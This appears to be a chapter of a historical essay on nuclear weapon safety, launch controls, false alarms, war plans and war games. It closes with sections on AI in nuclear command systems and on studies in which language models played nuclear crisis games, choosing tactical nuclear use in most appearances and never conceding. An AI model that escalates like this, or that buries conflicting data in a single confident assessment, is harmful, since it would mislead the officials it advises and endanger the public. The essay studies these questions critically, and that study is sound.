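The government decided against changing the W88. Greg Mello (1995), in an issue brief for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, quotes officials who told Congress that the change would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. The Navy instead began loading Trident missiles into submarines without their warheads and attaching the warheads afterwards, so that a dropped missile could not set them off. By then Drell and Peurifoy were arguing together against redesigning the nuclear parts of warheads. They thought that an untested change might make a weapon unreliable, and that a test ban would do more for nuclear safety worldwide than further improvements to part of the American force.

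Mello was campaigning against new spending on the laboratories, and he relies heavily on assurances from the officials responsible for the weapons. Drell and Peurifoy are better witnesses because both had spent years pressing for safer warheads. The argument continued at a workshop summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), where some experts thought designers could confidently add safety features when refurbishing warheads and others thought aggressive changes would be unwise.

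### Why the warnings took so long to work

The Drell panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, and fitting it required no nuclear tests. It was still adopted slowly, probably mainly because the Pentagon gave priority to new weapons. Improvements to old warheads shared a limited budget with new production, which came first. Officials also kept postponing repairs because a replacement was on its way. Each postponement could look sensible, since few people want to spend money on a weapon that is about to be retired, but replacements were often late. The SRAM II, which was meant to replace the SRAM-A, never arrived because Bush cancelled it in 1991.

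Responsibility was also divided. The Energy Department and its predecessors designed and built the warheads, while the Defense Department set the military requirements and operated the weapons. The Energy Department could identify a fault but could not order the Air Force to take a missile off a bomber. For more than three years before October 1990, the senior post in charge of the Energy Department's weapons programme was vacant or filled only by an acting head. The council that coordinated the two departments had two members from Defense and one from Energy. Both Moe's group and the Drell panel recommended that the Energy member chair the council when it discussed safety.

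Secrecy kept the dispute among people who mostly worked for these organisations. Sandia could brief 5,000 of them without the public or press hearing about it. After the press reported the danger of the SRAM-A, the government acted within weeks. But the Berlin Wall had also fallen the previous November, and keeping every bomber armed and ready mattered less than it had in 1974. Airborne alert had ended in similar circumstances in 1968. According to the National Security Archive, Stevens's 2001 history of weapon safety became public only in 2022, after a freedom of information request. In it he argues that the public should understand that the risk of an unintended detonation "cannot ever be really known".

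The lack of any accidental detonation made delay easier to defend. Officials could point to every crash and fire, including Damascus, as another occasion when the safeguards had held. The Drell panel thought this perception was one reason safety had received less urgency than yield and range, and warned that a successful "and lucky" system must not breed complacency. The departments did act quickly on the nuclear artillery shells, modifying them once new safety concerns emerged, and the panel praised them for it. With the SRAM-A, the engineers could only say that a fire might defeat the old safeguards, and the missile's defenders could reply that no fire ever had.

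## Launch controls and the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Strong links and insensitive explosive protect a warhead from fire and impact, but not from a crew that sends it the correct signals. States needed other controls to prevent unauthorised launches and to keep leaders from ordering a launch because of a false warning. They had real false warnings to study but no unauthorised launch, so they designed locks and rules against unauthorised launches by imagining how one might happen.

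### From a warning to a launch

The American procedure is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars later track the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the principle as comparing two independent sources that rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud may set off an infrared sensor, but it will not appear on radar as a missile.

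Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, judge whether a threat is real and bring more senior people into a conference call. Only the president can order a launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the later steps. The president proves his identity with a code printed on a card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns his order into a short encrypted message containing the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check the message against codes kept in a safe.

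| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost at once |
| Officers assess the data and may notify the president | Within minutes of launch |
| Radars pick up long-range missiles | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The command centre sends the order | About 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
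| Submarine missiles are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after crews receive the order |

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time a missile from Russia would take. If assessing a submarine attack takes five minutes, and sending the order and firing take three, the president has at most seven minutes to decide. This deadline applies mainly to land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos. American submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president does not have to launch in that time.

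The crews' procedure has to serve both "always" and "never". Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The officers in a crew turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Suppose each crew independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing to vote, whether because its radio is broken, its bunker is destroyed or its officers refuse. The launch fails only if at least four crews fail:

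P(no launch) = 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

That is about one chance in 2,000. Two crews would have to conspire to launch without authorisation, and they would also need unlocking codes that they do not hold. But the arrangement does not protect against a mistaken order from the president. If three crews thought the warning was false and refused to turn their keys, the other two could still launch the missiles.

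### Controls against unauthorised use

In a 1958 RAND memorandum, Fred Iklé called for more sensing devices in warheads and considered what a single disturbed or disloyal person might do with a nuclear weapon. He recommended screening people, locking weapons and requiring more than one person to arm them. Over the next few years the American armed services adopted a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In missile bunkers, engineers placed the two key switches too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

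The services also began checking people who worked with nuclear weapons for mental illness, heavy drinking, drug use and other signs of unreliability. In the mid-1970s they disqualified about 5,000 people a year out of nearly 120,000, or roughly 4 percent. Commanders could remove unfit people without waiting for a disaster, but thousands had already been working with the weapons before someone judged them unfit.

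In December 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs. At one base, German pilots sat in armed fighters, and the only visible American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The bombs legally belonged to the United States, but a pilot could have taken off with one. The tour led to permissive action links, which are locks that block part of the arming process until someone enters a code that the crew normally does not have. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

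Commanders elsewhere resisted locks because a lost code or a broken link with headquarters could prevent a legitimate launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the commanders installed the locks as ordered but defeated the purpose of the order.

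During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took about half a day to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link, the hotline, in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed messages, which gave leaders time to think and made hurried translation mistakes less likely. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Soviet commanders could see only that American carrier aircraft had taken off towards the fighting. President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were going to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked.

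### November 1979: test data on live screens

American officers had a lot of practice with ambiguous warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the lowest, senior commanders joined the next, and the highest would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 calls about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. Four incidents reached the middle level, and nobody had ever convened the highest.

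On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that data from a test scenario had entered the computers that produced live warnings. Press accounts blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software that was testing the computers, and NORAD could not reproduce exactly how it had reached the live displays.

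Officers caught the error by checking the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then the Air Force had launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post also took off without him aboard.

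Brown concluded that the incident was mostly reassuring. A later National Security Archive document collection is harder to reconcile with his account. According to its headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to the commands' reports, but he had reason to show the president that the system worked. Because the sources disagree about NORAD's judgement, on which everything else depended, Brown's six-minute figure should not be taken as settled.

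NORAD's staff had already seen the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate test computer, but the government had refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, the government built a test centre away from the command post for $16 million. According to Hart and Goldwater, officials approved the purchase in less than two months, though approval normally took a year or more. GAO expected the centre to prevent this type of false alarm.

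The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the incident and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, found the reply insulting and worried that American officials had become complacent. The two governments argued about the tone of the letters when they could have discussed what each would do if it detected the other's precautions.

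### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, because they might not escape if they waited for certainty. The display cleared, then showed long-range missiles from the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

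The fault was in the equipment that converted NORAD's warnings into messages. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater list three clues that exposed the error:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
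- The numbers did not change in the way they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data to them directly, as well as through NORAD. If the chip had produced the same plausible numbers everywhere, the officers would have had only one of the three clues.

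Three days later the false attack appeared again while NORAD was running its system in the same configuration to find the fault. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. GAO counts this as another middle-level conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places it below that level. Brown later wrote to Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

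According to Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, Odom phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report an attack, and later raised the number of missiles to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, since a chip that turned zeros into twos would produce a number like 2,200.

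GAO reported several corrections after June:

- New software checked that an outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD's commander had to release every warning message, and his staff gained a display of what the other command posts were receiving. Until then they had been unable to see it.
- Line checks used an ordinary communications message with no space for a number of missiles.

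SAC also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The command posts opened a continuous voice line as a temporary measure.

GAO also examined NORAD's wider computer programme, which was about five years late. In 1975, four Air Force offices had been managing eight contractors, and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that could not do its job properly. GAO attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, not to these problems. Scott Sagan objects that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator and were slow to examine how they had designed the system. The missing check supports his criticism, because parts fail in any large computer system and the designers had let one bad part send out an attack warning.

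The repairs addressed specific faults and left other sources of error in place. In 1985 GAO testified that false events were continuing and that computers at different commands still processed data differently.

### Petrov's judgement, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

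Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the radars had not confirmed an attack. He later said that he had been far from certain. His reasoning has a simple form:

odds of a real attack = (chance of an attack × chance that it would look like this) ÷ chance of a false alarm like this

Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given night is one in 100,000, that one attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and that the satellites falsely report five missiles one night in a thousand. When they report five missiles, the odds of a real attack are then one in 10,000. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might be one in a hundred, and the odds after the same alarm would be one in ten. An officer who dismissed it would be taking a much larger risk. Petrov's judgement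 was good, but it would have been harder to defend in such a crisis. September 1983 was already tense, because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month.

The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* overstates Petrov's role in crediting him with single-handedly choosing not to escalate. He had no authority to launch anything, and a launch would have required his superiors and the Soviet leadership to act on a warning that the radars did not support. But he could have passed the alarm upwards as genuine, which would have left them a few minutes to find the mistake.

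Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by checking these satellites against one in a different orbit. There is much less evidence for this case than for the American ones. The incident became public only in the 1990s, mostly through the recollections of people involved, and no Soviet counterpart to the GAO report is available. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar alarms there were.

### India's accidental launch in 2022

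On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Experts generally identified it as a BrahMos, which India fields as a conventional weapon. But as Knight-Boyle points out, early warning systems cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile during its few minutes in Pakistani airspace and did not retaliate.

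India acknowledged the launch two days later, first blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. In a later court case, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached.

This was an unauthorised launch between two nuclear-armed states, although not of a nuclear weapon. It is the closest case in the open record to the failure that locks and two-person rules are meant to prevent. India and Pakistan had a military hotline, but India reportedly did not use it to warn Pakistan. India also declined Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, so little is public about what India changed, and Pakistan has had to rely on India's assurances that it will not happen again.

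### Safeguards that hide faults or slow a response

Critics of adding more safeguards argue that each one can fail in its own way, encourage people to relax, or delay a needed response. The Thule bomber had already shown how a backup could look like an attack. A more ordinary example is the line checks that NORAD sent so that command posts would know at once if a line failed. In 1980, these messages carried the false warning of an attack.

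Several checks in a row can also make each person less careful. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people were supposed to verify what the missiles carried, but each failed to do so properly, and those doing the later checks assumed that the earlier ones had worked. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

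People may also not notice that a safeguard they rarely use has failed. Knight-Boyle recounts a report that President Clinton lost his authentication codes for months. The codes are meant to stop an impostor from ordering a launch, but losing them could have delayed a real order.

Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had handled the false data well in June 1980, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked whether the same officers could have responded in time to a real attack if stray data had come first. Telling SAC to compare two sources before starting the bombers' engines made a false alert less likely, but used up some of the few minutes the bombers would have had to escape a real attack.

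These cases give good reason to consider the possible side effects of a check before adding it, but weaker reason to avoid checks altogether. Changing the format of the line-check messages removed a hazard without adding any delay in an attack. Comparing direct sensor data with NORAD's warnings takes some time, but it showed that the attacks reported in both 1979 and 1980 were false.

Much of the conflict comes from the option to launch before enemy missiles land. Some analysts would give it up, so that a president would have to wait for better information. Others reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The option's critics have the better case on false warnings, because waiting would prevent a launch based on one even if every check had failed. The false alarms are not evidence of whether having to wait would weaken deterrence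 by tempting an enemy to attack the silos.

### Fail-safe reviews and AI

In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for hidden faults before an accident reveals them. They examine the weapons, warning systems and command procedures together and ask how these could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. In 1990 Cheney set up such a review under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and it finished in 1992. Its best-known result concerned missile submarines, whose crews had been physically able to launch without a code from outside. By 1997, 35 years after the government ordered locks for weapons in Europe, the Navy had added a control that required such a code.

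Congress required another independent review in the defence act for 2022, partly because a cyberattack could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon endorsed the independent review in its nuclear policy review that year. Older command systems had some protection because they were not connected to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects their modern replacements to be more exposed.

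The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. Most public debate concerns whether a machine might order a launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision, but no binding law requires human control (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that human control of the final decision is not enough, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and may shape what leaders believe before they decide.

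The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false alarms because they could compare NORAD's processed warnings with the sensor data, and in 1980 also because the numbers looked random. An AI system that combined all the data into one confident assessment could prevent that comparison, and its mistakes might look much more plausible than the numbers in 1980. A system that instead compared the sources and flagged disagreements might have found the faults sooner than the officers did.

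Brookings calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI trained on Soviet doctrine would have matched Petrov's judgement. A review could test whether officers still catch errors when they work with an AI, by feeding false data into a copy of the warning system with and without it. NORAD's separate test centre made such trials possible for ordinary software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that, with AI, reviewers may no longer be able to assume that such testing is adequate or that the systems will behave largely as intended.

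## War plans, war games and the effects they left out

Besides controlling launches to prevent a war that nobody intended, governments had to decide how many bombers to buy, where to keep them and what to attack. Officers usually answer such questions from the experience of earlier wars. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so civilian analysts could claim to know as much about it as generals did. By a well-known account, Alain Enthoven, a young economist at the Pentagon, told an Air Force general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Officers and analysts both had to rely on calculation and war games.

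### The bomber bases

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. In the early 1950s the United States relied on Strategic Air Command's bombers to make that threat. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at the RAND Corporation, studied where to base them. RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, completed the first phase of the study in 1953 and briefed it widely within the Air Force.

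The full analysis, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), appeared the next year. It started from a plan to keep about 1,600 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance aircraft on 30 bases in the United States and move most of the aircraft overseas once war began. B-47s could attack targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, which was a reason to base them close to the Soviet Union, but this also put them close to Soviet bombers.

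Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated how many aircraft each side would lose, including those caught on the ground. They found that a single Soviet strike with 120 atomic bombs on bases in the United States in 1956 could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20 percent. At overseas bases, the warning would usually be too short for that, and a few bombs could destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States.

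They recommended keeping the bombers at American bases and using the overseas ones only for refuelling, so that each aircraft would spend little time on the ground there. Refuelling only in the air would have avoided overseas bases, but a bombing campaign would have cost more than three times as much. They also wanted bombers to leave their bases automatically when radar detected enough unidentified aircraft. The threshold would be low enough to send them off two or three times a year for practice. Such launches are tolerable only if a false alarm can't start a war. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, credit Wohlstetter's circle with the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers sent off on a warning turn back unless they receive an order to attack.

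The study is a good example of analysis finding a weakness before an enemy could exploit it. Anyone with access could have checked the distances, the warning times and the number of aircraft per base. The Soviet threat was more speculative. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, and the large Soviet lead in bombers that American officials came to fear never existed. The Air Force had also begun to use some overseas bases for refuelling by the time the report came out. Vick and Ashby conclude in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* that RAND sometimes identified threats to air bases well before the Air Force acknowledged them, though this is RAND's account of its own work.

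The solution did not last long. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that these defences would be useless against ballistic missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. Wohlstetter (1958) then argued more generally, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that owning nuclear weapons does not automatically deter an attack. A country needs a second-strike force, one that can retaliate after an enemy attack. Such a force must be safe and affordable in peacetime, and it must be able to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets.

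These chances multiply. Suppose that 20 percent of the bombers survive the first strike, and that each of the four later steps succeeds 80 percent of the time. Then

share of the force that destroys its target = 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.08

If 80 percent survive, the share rises to about 0.33. Protecting the bombers on the ground is therefore worth as much as buying four times as many. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only a madman would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each of those bombers, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

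Wohlstetter said much less about whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack. He thought the United States might at times in the 1960s lack the power to deter them, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful of Soviet long-range missiles. Paul Warnke, President Carter's arms control director, said that Wohlstetter "believes in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons". Wohlstetter's distinction between striking first and striking second has nevertheless lasted, because it applies whatever the enemy intends. If neither side can disarm the other by striking first, neither has to rush to attack in a crisis. Hardened missile silos and submarines later gave the United States a force that could survive a first strike, though the Navy had its own reasons for wanting the submarines.

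### SIOP-62

By the late 1950s the Air Force, the Navy and several overseas commanders each had their own plans for nuclear attack, and their targets overlapped. In August 1960 the Pentagon told a joint staff at SAC's headquarters to write a single plan. That plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year (SIOP-62), took effect in April 1961.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, explains how the plan worked. Planners cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they grouped under 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States would send 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare,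 but all drew on the same mixture of military bases, government centres and cities. The president could withhold some strikes, but the briefing warned that this would involve "grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half its population, and 104 million in China. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), which published the estimates, adds 2.6 million deaths in Poland, where the targets included Soviet air defences. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files on the plan, gives a total of 285 million. Even if the United States struck first, the attack would severely damage only about 42 percent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, and the rest could still devastate American cities.

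Much of the destruction followed from a demand for near-certainty. If each weapon independently has a chance *p* of arriving and destroying its target, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons does so is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the number of weapons needed is

*n* = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at one half, a 70 percent chance of destruction takes an average of 1.7 weapons per target, 90 percent takes 3.3, and 99 percent takes 6.6. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told Robert McNamara in February 1961 that lowering the standard from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force required, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. Planners aimed for 97 percent against about 200 of the targets. They had reason to assign several weapons to each, since many bombers and missiles would fail or be destroyed. But the surplus weapons that arrived would also explode, and the planners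 did not count damage from weapons that missed.

Several people who saw the plan before it took effect criticized it. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and President Eisenhower's science adviser, visited SAC in November 1960 and reported that its rules produced "overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the findings "frighten the devil out of me". According to the National Security Archive, SAC's standards called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated in 1945. McNamara, the new defense secretary, thought the fallout could be "fantastic".

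Senior officers objected too. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, feared that fallout would endanger his own side. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power of SAC reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". The Navy and the Marines were competing with SAC for money and control, so they had their own reasons to criticize the plan, but Kistiakowsky had no such stake and reached similar conclusions.

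McNamara got a revised plan in 1962 with five main attack options, some of which avoided cities at first. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) shows that the new plan still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, and that workable options for limited attacks arrived only in the late 1970s. SAC's planners also had reasonable doubts, which no calculation could settle, that sparing Soviet cities would persuade the Soviet Union to spare American ones, or that headquarters could still control its forces once the bombs had fallen.

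Presidents did see estimates of what a nuclear war would do. A secret committee of the National Security Council studied the effects every year. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* suggests that one of the committee's briefings led Kennedy to remark, "And we call ourselves the human race."

### How war games worked

War games let people examine decisions that analysts took for granted when they calculated damage. In *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005), the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi describes how RAND's analysts used games and simulations in place of the experience nobody had. Some exercises were mostly arithmetic, using tables or computers to work out how many bombers got through, while in others people played the part of governments.

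In the political games that RAND ran from the mid-1950s, a control group wrote an opening crisis and gave it to teams representing different countries. Each team discussed its options and submitted a written move. The control group ruled on whether the move was possible, decided what happened next, sometimes added an accident or an uprising, and gave the teams the new situation. Afterwards the players discussed the reasons for their moves.

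Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed war games, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent in a game can think of some of them. Games could also show that two agencies were relying on the same aircraft, or that one side had read a warning as a threat, but they could not show how likely a war was. The control group decided how the other side's public reacted, whether communications survived and how much damage a bomb did, so a game tested a plan against the game designers' assumptions. Players could find the games gripping, which made the results more persuasive but no more accurate.

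Human players were often slow to use nuclear weapons. In 1961 Schelling ran games about a crisis over Berlin, and the organisers had difficulty getting a war started. The political scientist Reid Pauly later examined records of American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that experienced officials and officers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The players knew they were in a game, and may have been more or less cautious than they would have been in a real crisis.

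Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, is the best-known game that had the opposite result. Schelling helped to design it, and a large number of officers played it over about two weeks at the National Defense University in Washington. The strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He says the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly made the main American decisions, so that the game would test the government's actual strategy. As NATO began to lose a conventional war, the American side used a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet team took this as an attack on its country and replied with a massive strike. The United States did the same, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

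Bracken argues that the result shocked the participants and that the administration dropped ideas about limited nuclear war and became more restrained in its public language. The game's effect is hard to isolate. Ronald Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he was also briefed on the real war plan and saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The United States kept its plans for limited strikes and the option to launch under attack. The government has released only a heavily censored record of the game, so the claim for its influence depends largely on a participant's memory. The game probably reinforced doubts that senior officials already had.

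Proud Prophet is even weaker evidence about a real war, because it was run only once and Americans played the Soviet leaders. But it showed one way limited strikes could fail, and their advocates had to answer it, because the strategy required an enemy under nuclear attack to understand that the attack was limited.

### Language models as players

Language models make it possible to play a war game many times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

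On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

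| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the first column adds up to 32 uses in 42 appearances. Each game had two sides, so at least 16 of the 21 games included a nuclear attack. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

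GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline was part of a particular scenario.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats a widely reported claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In Payne's breakdown by threshold, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The same article objects that no government will let a model decide on a launch, and that there are no data from real nuclear wars to train one on. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds Payne's study of limited use for understanding real escalation. Leo Keay, who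 wrote the essay, gave military doctrine and historical cases to a model and simulated wars, including one over Taiwan. Nuclear use in his simulations usually came when one side was about to lose a regional war, and it mostly stayed limited.

The design of Payne's games may explain some of the models' aggression. Every game produced a winner, one of the two countries had a leader described as tolerant of risk, and losing at the deadline was final. No people played the same scenarios, so the results can't show that the models were more willing than officials to use nuclear weapons.

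A much larger test gave different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for single decisions and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 percent of answers. When the researchers asked an escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

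GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The contrast suggests that a model's readiness to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on how the game is set up, and that one answer is a poor guide to the next. That would be worrying in a system that advises officials, even if it never controls a weapon. Jensen and colleagues repeated each question and changed one detail at a time, which organizers of human war games seldom had the resources to do.

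### The fire damage that planners did not count

The games and war plans took their damage figures from the same kind of calculation, which for decades left out fire. As the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden recounts in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), American planners estimated whether a weapon's blast would destroy a building but ignored the fires its heat would start. Eden argues that for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, fire would typically destroy two to five times the area that blast would. In her main example, a 300-kiloton explosion near the Pentagon starts fires that merge and burn 40 to 65 square miles of Washington and its surroundings.

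Fire matters more for large weapons because heat and blast spread differently. In clear air, the radius at which a given amount of heat arrives grows roughly with the square root of yield, compared with the cube root for blast. In terms of area,

blast area ∝ yield^(2/3), and heated area ∝ yield

The blast from a one-megaton weapon damages about 16 times the area that the Hiroshima bomb's blast did, but its heat can start fires over about 67 times the area. Haze and cloud reduce the figure for fires.

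Planners must have known that bombs start fires, since American bombers had burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and the Hiroshima bomb had caused a firestorm. Eden attributes the omission to "organisational frames", her term for shared assumptions about which problems an organisation should solve. Before and during the Second World War, American air doctrine favoured precise attacks on factories and other specific targets, and analysts learned to predict blast damage to particular structures. After the war, the Air Force hired structural engineers, who used the surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to rate buildings by their resistance to blast. The ratings went into handbooks, and research money went into improving them. Fire specialists worked separately with much less funding, which is partly why fire continued to seem too unpredictable to include.

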